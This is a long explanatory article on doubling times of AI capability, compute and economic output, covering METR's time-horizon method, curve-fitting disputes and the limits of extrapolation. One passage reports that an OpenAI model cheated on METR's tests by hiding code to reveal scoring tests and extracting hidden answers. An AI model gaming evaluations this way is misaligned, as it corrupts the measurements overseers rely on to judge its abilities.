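# Doubling times of AI capability and economic output, and the limits of extrapolating them

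## Growth rates, doubling times and the shapes of growth

The doubling time of a growing quantity is how long it takes to double at its current rate of growth. Demographers use it for populations and economists for national income, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now use it for what AI systems can do. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. This length, called the model's time horizon, has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days on the data since 2024 alone. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, an article by Wynne and Derr for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, puts the growth of US output per person since 1870 at about 1.9 percent a year. At that rate, output per person doubles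 in 37 years, which is roughly 70 to 150 times as long as the time horizon takes to double.

The two figures are compatible because a model that can do tasks twice as long doesn't necessarily produce twice as much. But many people expect advances in AI capability to speed up economic growth, and they disagree widely about how much. Some forecasts have AI adding a few tenths of a percentage point to annual growth, while others have world output doubling every two or three years.

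### The doubling formula

A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year is (1 + g)^T times as large after T years. Set that equal to 2, take logarithms, and the doubling time is

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 10 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 5% | 14 years | 1.6 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 |
| 15% | 5.0 years | 4.0 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |
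| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |

Textbooks often estimate doubling time with the Rule of 70, which divides 70 by the percentage growth rate (as in Macmillan's *Growth Rates*). The rule works well at the growth rates of ordinary economies but becomes inaccurate at much higher ones. At 100 percent a year, it gives a doubling time of 0.7 years instead of 1.

The economist Charles Jones reports in *The Facts of Economic Growth* that US output per person rose from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, nearly 17-fold. Four doublings make a factor of 16, so output per person doubled slightly more than four times in 144 years, or about once every 35 years.

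World output, which also grows because the population does, has risen by about 3 percent a year since 1900 and doubles every 20 to 30 years, according to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Its researchers call growth ten times as fast, 30 percent a year, "explosive growth". At that rate, each year would bring as much economic progress as ten years do today.

A doubling time of T years corresponds to an annual growth rate of g = 2^(1/T) − 1. A quantity that doubles every 196 days grows about 3.6-fold each year, and one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold. After two years, the first has grown about 13-fold and the second nearly 300-fold, although both doubling times amount to "a few months".

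### Four shapes

In mathematics, "exponential" describes growth at a constant percentage rate, whether fast or slow, though in everyday speech it means fast. The US economy grows exponentially at 1.9 percent a year, and an economy growing at a steady 30 percent would too.

Exponential growth follows the equation dy/dt = g·y, where dy/dt is the amount that y gains per unit of time and g is constant. The gain is always the same share of y's current value, so every doubling takes the same amount of time. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where 1, 10 and 100 are equally spaced, exponential growth is a straight line. Jones's chart of US output per person, in Conversable Economist's *The remarkable steadiness of US economic growth* (2023), is very close to a straight line over 150 years.

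Logistic growth follows an S-shaped curve given by dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/K), where K is a ceiling. While y is far below K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. Going from 1 to 2 percent of the ceiling takes only 1.5 percent longer than it would with no ceiling. Going from 25 to 50 percent takes 58 percent longer, and after that y approaches the ceiling without ever doubling again.

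Hyperbolic growth follows dy/dt = a·y². The percentage growth rate is proportional to y, so it rises as y grows. The solution is y = C/(t* − t), with C = 1/a, which goes to infinity as the time t approaches the date t*. Growth theorists call t* a singularity, a narrower sense of the word than the popular one, which is the moment when AI surpasses human intelligence. According to *A Toy Model Mechanism for Greater-Than-Exponential Human Population Growth*, Korotayev, Malkov and Khaltourina showed that a curve of this kind fits ten thousand years of human population quite well.

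Growth is slower than exponential when a quantity keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls. For example, if dy/dt = a·√y, then y grows like the square of time. It has no upper limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

Three of these shapes belong to one family. Take

dy/dt = y^(1+e)

and divide both sides by y. The percentage growth rate is then y^e, and the sign of e settles the shape. With e at zero the rate is always 1 and growth is exponential. A positive e makes the rate rise as y grows, and a negative e makes it fall. (The logistic curve stands outside the family because of its ceiling.) A little calculus gives a convenient rule: each doubling takes 2^(−e) times as long as the one before.

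Suppose the first doubling takes 8 years and e is 1, so that each doubling takes half as long as the last. The doublings take 8, 4, 2, 1 years and so on, and their sum approaches 16 years, so the singularity is 16 years away. In general, if the first doubling takes T years and each later one takes a fraction r of the time the previous one took, the singularity is T/(1 − r) years away.

| e | First doubling | Second doubling | Singularity after |
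|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 years | 4.0 years | 16 years |
| 0.5 | 8 years | 5.7 years | 27 years |
| 0.1 | 8 years | 7.5 years | 119 years |
| 0 | 8 years | 8.0 years | never |
| −0.5 | 8 years | 11.3 years | never |

The time taken by the second doubling differs by only about six months between the rows for 0.1 and 0. Hardly any real data series is precise enough to show that difference, yet on paper growth reaches infinity in 119 years at 0.1 and never does at 0.

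Shrinking doubling times lead to a singularity, where the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, only if they shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. If they run 8, 4, 2.7, 2, 1.6 years and so on (8 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5...), growth is always faster than exponential, but the sum has no limit, so the curve never reaches infinity. Many papers call both kinds of growth "superexponential", which blurs the difference.

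No real quantity reaches infinity. In the 16-year example, the tenth doubling would take under six days and the twentieth eight minutes. Robert Solow, whose growth model is the standard one in economics, had little patience with such curves, and joked that passing any bound eventually is quite different from doing so "before Christmas". Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study of world output since 10,000 BCE, points out that real innovations take time to spread, and that these lags rule out an infinite result but still allow an extremely large one.

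### Inputs, capability and output

Statements that "AI is doubling" every so many months mix up three kinds of quantity. Inputs are the computing power, money and researchers' time that developers put in. Capability is what the resulting systems can do, which METR's time horizon, for example, measures by the length of the tasks they can complete. Output is the value of what people and machines produce with those systems, usually measured by GDP. These three quantities can grow at different rates.

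At Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, capability has recently outpaced one of its inputs, training compute (the computing power that goes into making a model). METR studied the company's internal research for 11 weeks and published its findings in November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on an index of capability tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and it attributed most of the speed-up as of October 2026 to AI itself. A forecast based only on the growth of training compute would have missed the speed-up.

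The gap between capability and output may be wider. METR's test tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a computer, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, since most jobs involve other people and results that no program can grade. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their daily work. He finds that the tasks AI manages there are far shorter than benchmark trends imply, and that at an 80 percent success rate OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasters had projected. His figures come from real work, where any effect on output has to begin, but four months at one company is weak evidence for a trend, and he uses little data from Anthropic.

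A further problem is that capability has no natural unit, so the shape of its growth depends on the scale used. If time horizons grow exponentially, their logarithms grow linearly, though both describe the same models. GDP at least has prices to weigh one product against another.

### GDP, productivity, levels and growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the goods and services a country produces in a year. Real GDP excludes changes in the general price level. If a country produces 2 percent more and prices rise by 3 percent, its GDP in current money rises by about 5 percent and its real GDP by 2 percent. GDP can double because the population doubles, because output per person doubles, or through a mixture of the two. Living standards follow GDP per person, which equals average income because all spending becomes somebody's income. If output per person grows at 1.9 percent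 a year and population at 1 percent, total GDP doubles in 24 years but GDP per person takes 37, so any comparison with AI trends has to use the same measure throughout.

Output per person can rise because workers have more machines, or because the same workers and machines yield more. Economists call the second source total factor productivity (TFP), and a common way of writing it is

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

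where Y is output, K capital (machines, buildings, software), L labour, α the weight of capital and A is TFP. In growth rates, output grows by the growth of A, plus α times the growth of capital, plus (1 − α) times the growth of labour. Let α be one third, and let capital grow by 3 percent a year, labour by 1 percent and output by 3 percent. Capital then accounts for 1 point and labour for about 0.7, which leaves 1.3 for TFP.

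Nobody observes TFP directly. Economists calculate it as a remainder, so it includes any error in the other terms. They mainly take it to represent knowledge. Roodman quotes Paul Romer's example of iron oxide, which was once useful only as a pigment, but a century later manufacturers were putting it on plastic tape to make video recordings. Solow's model produces steady long-run growth because it assumes that TFP grows at a constant rate set outside the model. The model's steady growth is therefore not independent evidence that growth will stay steady.

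A new technology can raise output once, or it can raise the rate at which output grows. Economists speak of a level effect and a growth effect. Take an economy that produces 100 and grows by 2 percent a year:

| | After 10 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 122 | 269 |
| Level effect: a one-time rise of 10% | 134 | 296 |
| Growth effect: 3% a year instead of 2% | 134 | 438 |

After ten years the two are indistinguishable. After fifty, the level effect is still worth 10 percent and the growth effect 63 percent.

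Many forecasts of faster growth describe level effects spread over some years. Wynne and Derr think it reasonable to assume that AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade, the low end of a range from economists at Goldman Sachs. If growth then returns to its old rate, output per person will be permanently about 3 percent higher than it would have been, but its doubling time will return to 37 years. With Goldman's median of 1.5 points, the gain would be about 16 percent. To have a lasting growth effect, AI would have to keep speeding up the discovery of new ideas, and Wynne and Derr find only anecdotal support for that so far.

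Measurement error can also affect levels more than growth rates. Multiplying every point in a series by the same factor changes its level but not its doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. At METR's doubling times of 196 days (since 2019) and 131 days (since 2023), a factor of 2.3 shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by about eight and five months respectively. This is one pseudonymous author's reanalysis, and he could not test for one bias he identifies. If the people timed on the harder tasks were also more skilled, the doubling time would also be wrong.

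### What an extrapolation assumes

When we extend a trend line, we assume that whatever produced the trend will continue as before, but the line contains no information about whether it will.

Extrapolating past growth sometimes works. An economist in 1929 who drew a straight line through the logarithm of US output per person since 1880 and extended it to 1987 would have missed by only about 5 percent, despite a depression and a world war in between. In 1960 the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and, tongue in cheek, gave 13 November 2026 as the date it would become infinite. As Roodman notes, population growth instead peaked in 1968 at 2.1 percent a year and has since halved. Both curves fitted the past well, but larger populations had grown faster only as long as prosperity led people to have more children, and in most of the world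 women began to have fewer as living standards rose.

A truly exponential series has the same doubling time over every stretch of the data, apart from noise, so comparing stretches is a partial check for exponential growth. The doubling time of US output per person is fairly stable. The website Nintil puts average growth at 1.76 percent a year since 1800 and 1.95 percent since 1870, which gives doubling times of 40 and 36 years. The doubling time of METR's time horizon varies much more, at 196 days since 2019, 131 since 2023 and 89 since 2024. The time horizon may be growing faster than exponentially, or its growth rate may have risen once and then held steady. METR adds that the estimates are somewhat sensitive to which tasks are in the test.

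The best argument for extrapolating the economy's growth trend is that it has persisted through earlier major technologies. Wynne and Derr observe that electrification, the combustion engine and the computer each looked as important in their day as AI does now, and US growth stayed near 1.9 percent through all of them. Open Philanthropy replies that 120 years is a short record. Ten thousand years ago, world output took around 3,000 years to double, by rough estimates, and an economist a thousand years ago would have had no reason to expect it to double every 30 years. This doesn't show that growth will speed up again, but it does mean that the past century of steady growth isn't enough to settle the question. That would also require an explanation of what kept growth steady and whether AI would change it.

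## How fast AI inputs and capability have been doubling

METR calculates all its doubling times for AI capability with one procedure, which converts pass-or-fail results on about 200 computer tasks into a growth rate.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to one very slow person. The current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, from chores of a few seconds to projects of more than 20 hours. METR has no usable human time for 29 percent of these tasks and relies on an expert's estimate instead (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

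AI models then attempt the same tasks, typically six to eight times each, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a human time t, and h and β are the values that best fit the model's record. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β).

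For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, a research note by METR (2026) gives a 50 percent horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. The 80 percent horizon is only about 1 hour 10 minutes, which makes β roughly 0.6. The curve then predicts:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 96% |
| 1 hour | 81% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so the last row is pure extrapolation.

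A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks at its 50 percent horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours in METR's original measurements, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across the whole dataset, Nguyen and Fithian find that all of a model's attempts at a task have the same outcome 83 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent if the attempts were independent. A model that fails a task once will therefore often fail it again.

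In the last step, METR takes the models that set a record when they came out, plots the logarithm of h against release date, and fits a straight line. If the line rises by b per day (in natural logarithms), the doubling time is ln 2 / b. The earlier steps don't use release dates, so they don't force growth to look exponential. On data up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that an S-curve fits METR's data at least as well.

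### The doubling times, and what moves them

| Data | Doubling time of the 50% horizon | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| Later readings, 2026 | about 4 months | about 8-fold |

The UK AI Security Institute's later *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) puts the doubling time of METR's 80 percent horizon at 4.2 months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports a doubling "roughly every four months". Both estimates are close to METR's figure for the data since 2023 and noticeably longer than the 89-day estimate.

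The 89-day figure is also the least reliable of METR's three, because it covers the fewest models and METR gives no confidence interval for it. Even for the data since 2023, the 95 percent interval runs from 107 to 161 days, which is equivalent to a rise of about 5-fold to 11-fold each year.

The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the two sets of models were mostly the same. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty from the original ones.

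These January figures all predate a correction that METR made on 3 March 2026. Until then, its fitting procedure penalised large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow and overstated the 50 percent horizons of strong models. Removing the penalty cut the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and changed earlier ones less. A 20 percent cut is about a third of a doubling, or a month of progress at the fastest of METR's rates, so the correction matters more for statements about a particular model than for the trend.

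### Where the measurement runs out

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. Only 31 of its tasks take eight hours or more, and humans have successfully completed just five of those under timed conditions. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

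There are so few hard tasks that the easy ones largely determine the horizon estimate. In the March note, METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores. The 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the scores had gone up. A few odd failures on trivial tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and without them it dropped more steeply and reached 50 percent at a shorter task length. The 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

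A few tasks can have just as large an effect. Leaving out the 15 percent of tasks that are public lowers Opus 4.6's time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR traces nearly all the difference to a group of machine-learning optimisation problems that the model is very good at. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these problems.

Horizons also depend on noisy estimates of how long tasks take humans. The tasks rated longest are likely to be ones whose length someone overestimated, and METR calculates that correcting for this could lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40 percent, with a very wide margin of error. But METR averages only the successful human attempts, and when ErnestScribbler accounted for the failed ones, horizons rose by 28 to 47 percent.

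The gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons is a separate problem, since it would remain even with perfect data. For Opus 4.6 it is a factor of ten. At a doubling time of 131 days, a tenfold rise takes about 15 months, so the first model to complete a given task half the time and the first to do it four times out of five could come more than a year apart. Many uses need better than either. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and the result would be extremely sensitive to broken tasks and to the method. (The fitted curve for Opus 4.6 would put it at around 20 seconds, which is mostly a sign of how badly the curve handles stray failures.)

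METR says that the 50 and 80 percent trends have been very similar on its own tasks, but they may differ on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives estimated success rates for AI agents on tasks from the company's own research. From March to October 2026, success rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve fitted to the midpoints of those two bands puts the 50 percent horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. On the same curves, the 80 percent horizon barely grew, from 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough, because each curve is fitted to only two points and both 80 percent figures lie far below the shortest task in the data. Still, the result is consistent with Naam's complaint that forecasts based on METR's chart have run well ahead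 of OpenAI's 80 percent horizon.

Cheating does more damage to the measurement than any of this. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. On one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to score it. On another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon depends almost entirely on what METR does with such attempts:

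| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The upper bound of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about 20 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors, so it was partly using the trend to interpret a measurement that should serve as evidence about the trend.

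*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update of 20 November, examines capabilities relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did much worse on work that required judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Time horizons are hard to estimate from results like these, because there is no curve to fit when no model can do a task.

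### An index with no doubling time

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks. It uses a statistical model to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is, so Epoch can compare models that have few tests in common. The drawback, Nguyen and Fithian note, is that the index has no outside unit, such as hours of human work, so its numbers are harder to interpret.

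GPT-4 scored 125.8 on the index in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch estimated that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. Its later estimate, using data to September 2026, is 14 points a year.

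These scores don't give a meaningful doubling time, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. The rise from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra is 33 percent in three and a half years, which would mean a doubling every 8.6 years. If Epoch subtracted 120 from every score, the order of the models and the distances between them would stay the same, but GPT-4 would have 5.8 points and GPT-6 Astra 47, and the doubling time would be 14 months.

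METR's chart shows a doubling in the length of tasks, measured in minutes of human work. Minutes have a real zero, so one task can be twice as long as another whether we count in seconds or days. But we can't say whether the models are "twice as capable" until we choose a unit of capability. For example, OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months, from 23 to 46 percent, while their failure rate fell by less than a third, from 77 to 54 percent. The success rate also can't double twice more, because it would pass 100 percent.

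The steady rise in points on Epoch's index and the exponential growth in METR's horizon may be the same progress measured in different units. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the index rose by 24 points while METR's horizon grew from 3.5 to 214 minutes. That is nearly six doublings, so each doubling corresponded to about 4 points. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar relationship in METR's own data. They estimated an ability score for each model without tying it to how long tasks take humans, and after rescaling, the scores almost coincided with METR's horizons on a logarithmic axis.

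An index like Epoch's can still show whether progress has sped up, if a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured the speed-up at Anthropic this way, using the company's own version of the index. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the study's broader conclusions.

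Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI meets the condition. One degree Celsius is always the same amount of extra heat, he says, but no existing scale of AI capability has steps of equal size, so claims that progress is exponential or has hit a wall have no firm basis. This overstates the case against METR's horizon, which at least measures something definite, the length of tasks. But there is direct evidence that METR's scale has unequal steps too. When Nguyen and Fithian used the data to estimate how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans, they found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold rises and look identical on METR's chart. The leading models crossed that easy stretch between 2023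 and early 2025, which falls within the periods where METR finds the fastest doubling. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result suggests that some of those doublings took less progress than others.

### Training compute and algorithmic efficiency

Inputs are easier to measure than capability. Training compute is a count of arithmetic operations, so it has a natural unit and a true zero. Epoch AI's *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (2024) found that it grew by a factor of 4 to 5 a year between 2010 and 2024, doubling every five to six months.

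Improvements in algorithmic efficiency also reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Estimates of the yearly reduction range from a factor of about 3 to a factor of about 60, so the estimates probably don't all measure the same thing.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, give an estimate at the low end. They found that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or fell nearly 3-fold a year. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, instead estimated how much compute later models needed to match an earlier model's scores on tests of capability. That comparison includes improvements that text prediction mostly misses, such as better training data and the additional training that teaches a model to reason or follow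 instructions. It also makes later models look more efficient than they are, because a small model can learn from the answers of a much larger one, and the comparison doesn't count the compute that went into the larger one.

Model size is another reason for the spread. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the biggest gains come from innovations that save more compute the larger the model is. The same innovation can therefore look like a small improvement in a laboratory test and a huge one at the frontier, so no single rate of efficiency growth holds for every model size.

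Forecasters often multiply the two inputs to get "effective compute", the amount of computing that older methods would need to match today's training runs. With compute growing 4-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows 12-fold and doubles about every 100 days. If efficiency grows 60-fold instead, effective compute grows 240-fold and doubles every 46 days. But the 60-fold figure is the fall in the cost of catching up with last year's best model. It doesn't mean that the leading developer can get 60 times as much out of its next training run.

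## Why the same data fit different curves

The doubling times in the last section describe past growth. Curves that diverge widely later can fit that growth about equally well, because the differences between them stay smaller than the measurement errors for a long time.

### How long a ceiling stays hidden

The logistic equation has the solution

y = K / (1 + e^(−x)), with x = r(t − t₀)

where K is the ceiling and t₀ is the date at which y reaches half of it. Well before t₀, e^(−x) is far larger than 1, so y is almost exactly K·e^x. This is the exponential on which the logistic curve starts out. Dividing the first curve by the second gives

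y / (K·e^x) = 1 / (1 + e^x) = 1 − y/K

The percentage by which the logistic curve has fallen below its exponential is therefore the percentage of the ceiling it has reached.

| Share of ceiling reached | Position relative to the exponential | Doubling time at the current growth rate (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% below | 1.01 |
| 10% | 10% below | 1.1 |
| 25% | 25% below | 1.3 |
| 50% | half as high | 2 |
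| 90% | a tenth as high | 10 |

METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) puts the error bars on a model's time horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models such as Claude Opus 4.5. Its author had no idea whether that model's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. If growth is logistic, errors this large mean that a single model would have to be about halfway to the ceiling before its result looked out of line with an exponential. Going from 10 to 50 percent of the ceiling takes 3.2 of the original doubling times, or about 14 months at METR's doubling time of 131 days.

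Several models give a better test than one, partly because their errors tend to go in the same direction and so cancel out when the models are compared. By the halfway point, the growth rate has also halved, which should eventually be visible in the data. But measuring a growth rate requires a series of models, and *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR's chart shows a trend over several years but is too noisy to show one over shorter periods. Forecasters also don't know the original exponential. They fit one to data that may already be bending, which makes the gap between the two curves look smaller than it is.

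### A plateau in METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a logistic curve to the 15 record-setting models in METR's original data, the last of them from November 2025. METR had also fitted a logistic curve and found an inflection point (t₀, the date when the curve reaches half its ceiling) far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, two months before GPT-5 came out with a horizon of a little over two hours. Their curve therefore implies a ceiling of less than about five hours.

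The result from Ge and colleagues depends heavily on how they measure error. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10 percent miss counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. Ge and colleagues minimise squared errors in the horizon itself. A 10 percent miss on a two-hour horizon then adds 144 to the total (12 minutes squared), while predicting zero for GPT-4's four-minute horizon adds only 16. The last few models therefore determine almost the whole curve. Those models had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR's suite had only 14 tasks, according to *How to game the METR plot*.

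Their second model has more of a theory behind it. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ · B · (1 + γ₂ · R)

B is the ability of the base model. R is the contribution of reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem in steps, and it counts only for models that have had this training. Each follows its own logistic curve. In the fitted version, B reached its inflection point in November 2024 and R was due to reach its own in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off, unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

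| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| One logistic curve | 27 |
| Two components, both logistic | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two components, both flexible splines | 512 |
| Two components, both exponential | 2,875 |

Ge and colleagues say the comparison with METR's curve is not rigorous, because their model has more parameters, and unfair, because they fitted the curves by different criteria and tested them on the data used for fitting. The model with two exponential components is the same as METR's exponential when γ₂ is close to zero, so it should be able to fit at least as well. Yet the last row shows that its error is eight times as large, so the scores reflect the fitting method as well as the shape of the curve.

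Models released since then have ruled out the single logistic curve. METR's switch to a larger task suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent, and raising the curve's ceiling by the same amount would put it just under eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours, and in May METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 or more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time during 2025 at roughly 3.5 months, so growth was unusually fast in the year when the curve shows it slowing down.

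The two-part model is harder to test. Its predictions up to July 2026 were close to those of METR's long-run trend, and both were too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* calculated early in 2026 that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and raised the forecast to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. Models had come most of the way to 24 hours by May. Few comparable horizons are available after July, when the two curves separate, but Epoch's index kept rising at its usual pace until September, and METR's November update found some capabilities still growing exponentially. That makes a general plateau in the second half of 2026 unlikely. Ge and colleagues could answer that a new breakthrough had arrived, and unless breakthroughs can be recognised in advance, it is hard to see what would count against their model.

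### Refitting the pass-or-fail results

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed the results on individual tasks using item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each exam question's difficulty and each student's ability together. Here the AI models are the students and the tasks are the questions. He modelled the growth of ability over time in four different ways, and all four fitted the data about equally well.

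| Growth of ability | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential horizon) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic (faster than exponential) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levels off at a ceiling | almost never | almost never |

These are average dates at 50 percent success, and each has a range of a year or more. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the data hardly changed his estimate of that date from whatever he had assumed. A METR researcher replied that results going back to 2019 would probably favour an exponential or something slightly faster. Moss added the older models and still found no clear winner, though his power-law fit suggested that growth slower than exponential was unlikely.

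The 80 percent horizon depends even more on the statistical model. METR estimated it at 42 minutes for an AI model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5. Moss's statistical model gave about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but only 5 minutes for a task picked at random, because some tasks are far harder than their length suggests. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model, and his 80 percent horizons for recent AI models were about twice METR's.

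In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian compared four ways of turning task results into horizons. The first is METR's original method, which fits each AI separately. The second gives all the AIs the same slope, so that success falls off equally steeply with task length for each of them. The third replaces the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve f:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

As in METR's curve, p is the chance of success and t is the human time. The AI's ability is α, and β and f are the same for every AI. The fourth also gives each task its own difficulty and accounts for related tasks and repeated attempts tending to have similar outcomes.

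Each method was fitted to about four fifths of the 79 task families and used to predict the results on the rest. The two methods with a flexible curve did better than the shared-slope method on all 12 measures of accuracy, although for most individual AIs the difference was too small to be sure of. Horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which belong to models of GPT-4's generation, change the most, and some move outside METR's original 95 percent intervals. The methods give nearly the same horizons for the strongest models, so the latest points on METR's chart, which matter most to forecasters, stay about where they were.

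Their curve f does affect how far anyone can extend the exponential trend. It converts human time into difficulty for an AI, and METR's tasks only determine its shape up to about 30 hours of human time. If f is nearly flat beyond that, difficulty hardly rises with task length, and steady gains in ability would make horizons rise sharply. If f is steep, the same gains would make horizons appear to level off. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect f to stay roughly straight for longer tasks, as it is for shorter ones.

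### Doublings that get shorter

In its main forecasts, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the one before, even without AI helping with the research. In an early version, each doubling took 10 percent less time than the last. Comparing three curves shows how soon the data could confirm this. All three start at the same point and at first double in four months. One has a ceiling at 20 times its starting value, one is exponential, and in the third each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last.

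| Months later | With a ceiling | Exponential | Shrinking doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 12 | 6.4 | 8 | 10 |
| 24 | 16 | 64 | 415 |
| 36 | 19 | 512 | 3.8 million |

After a year, the highest curve is only 1.6 times the lowest, a difference within METR's error bars for a single model. After 40 months, the third curve reaches infinity.

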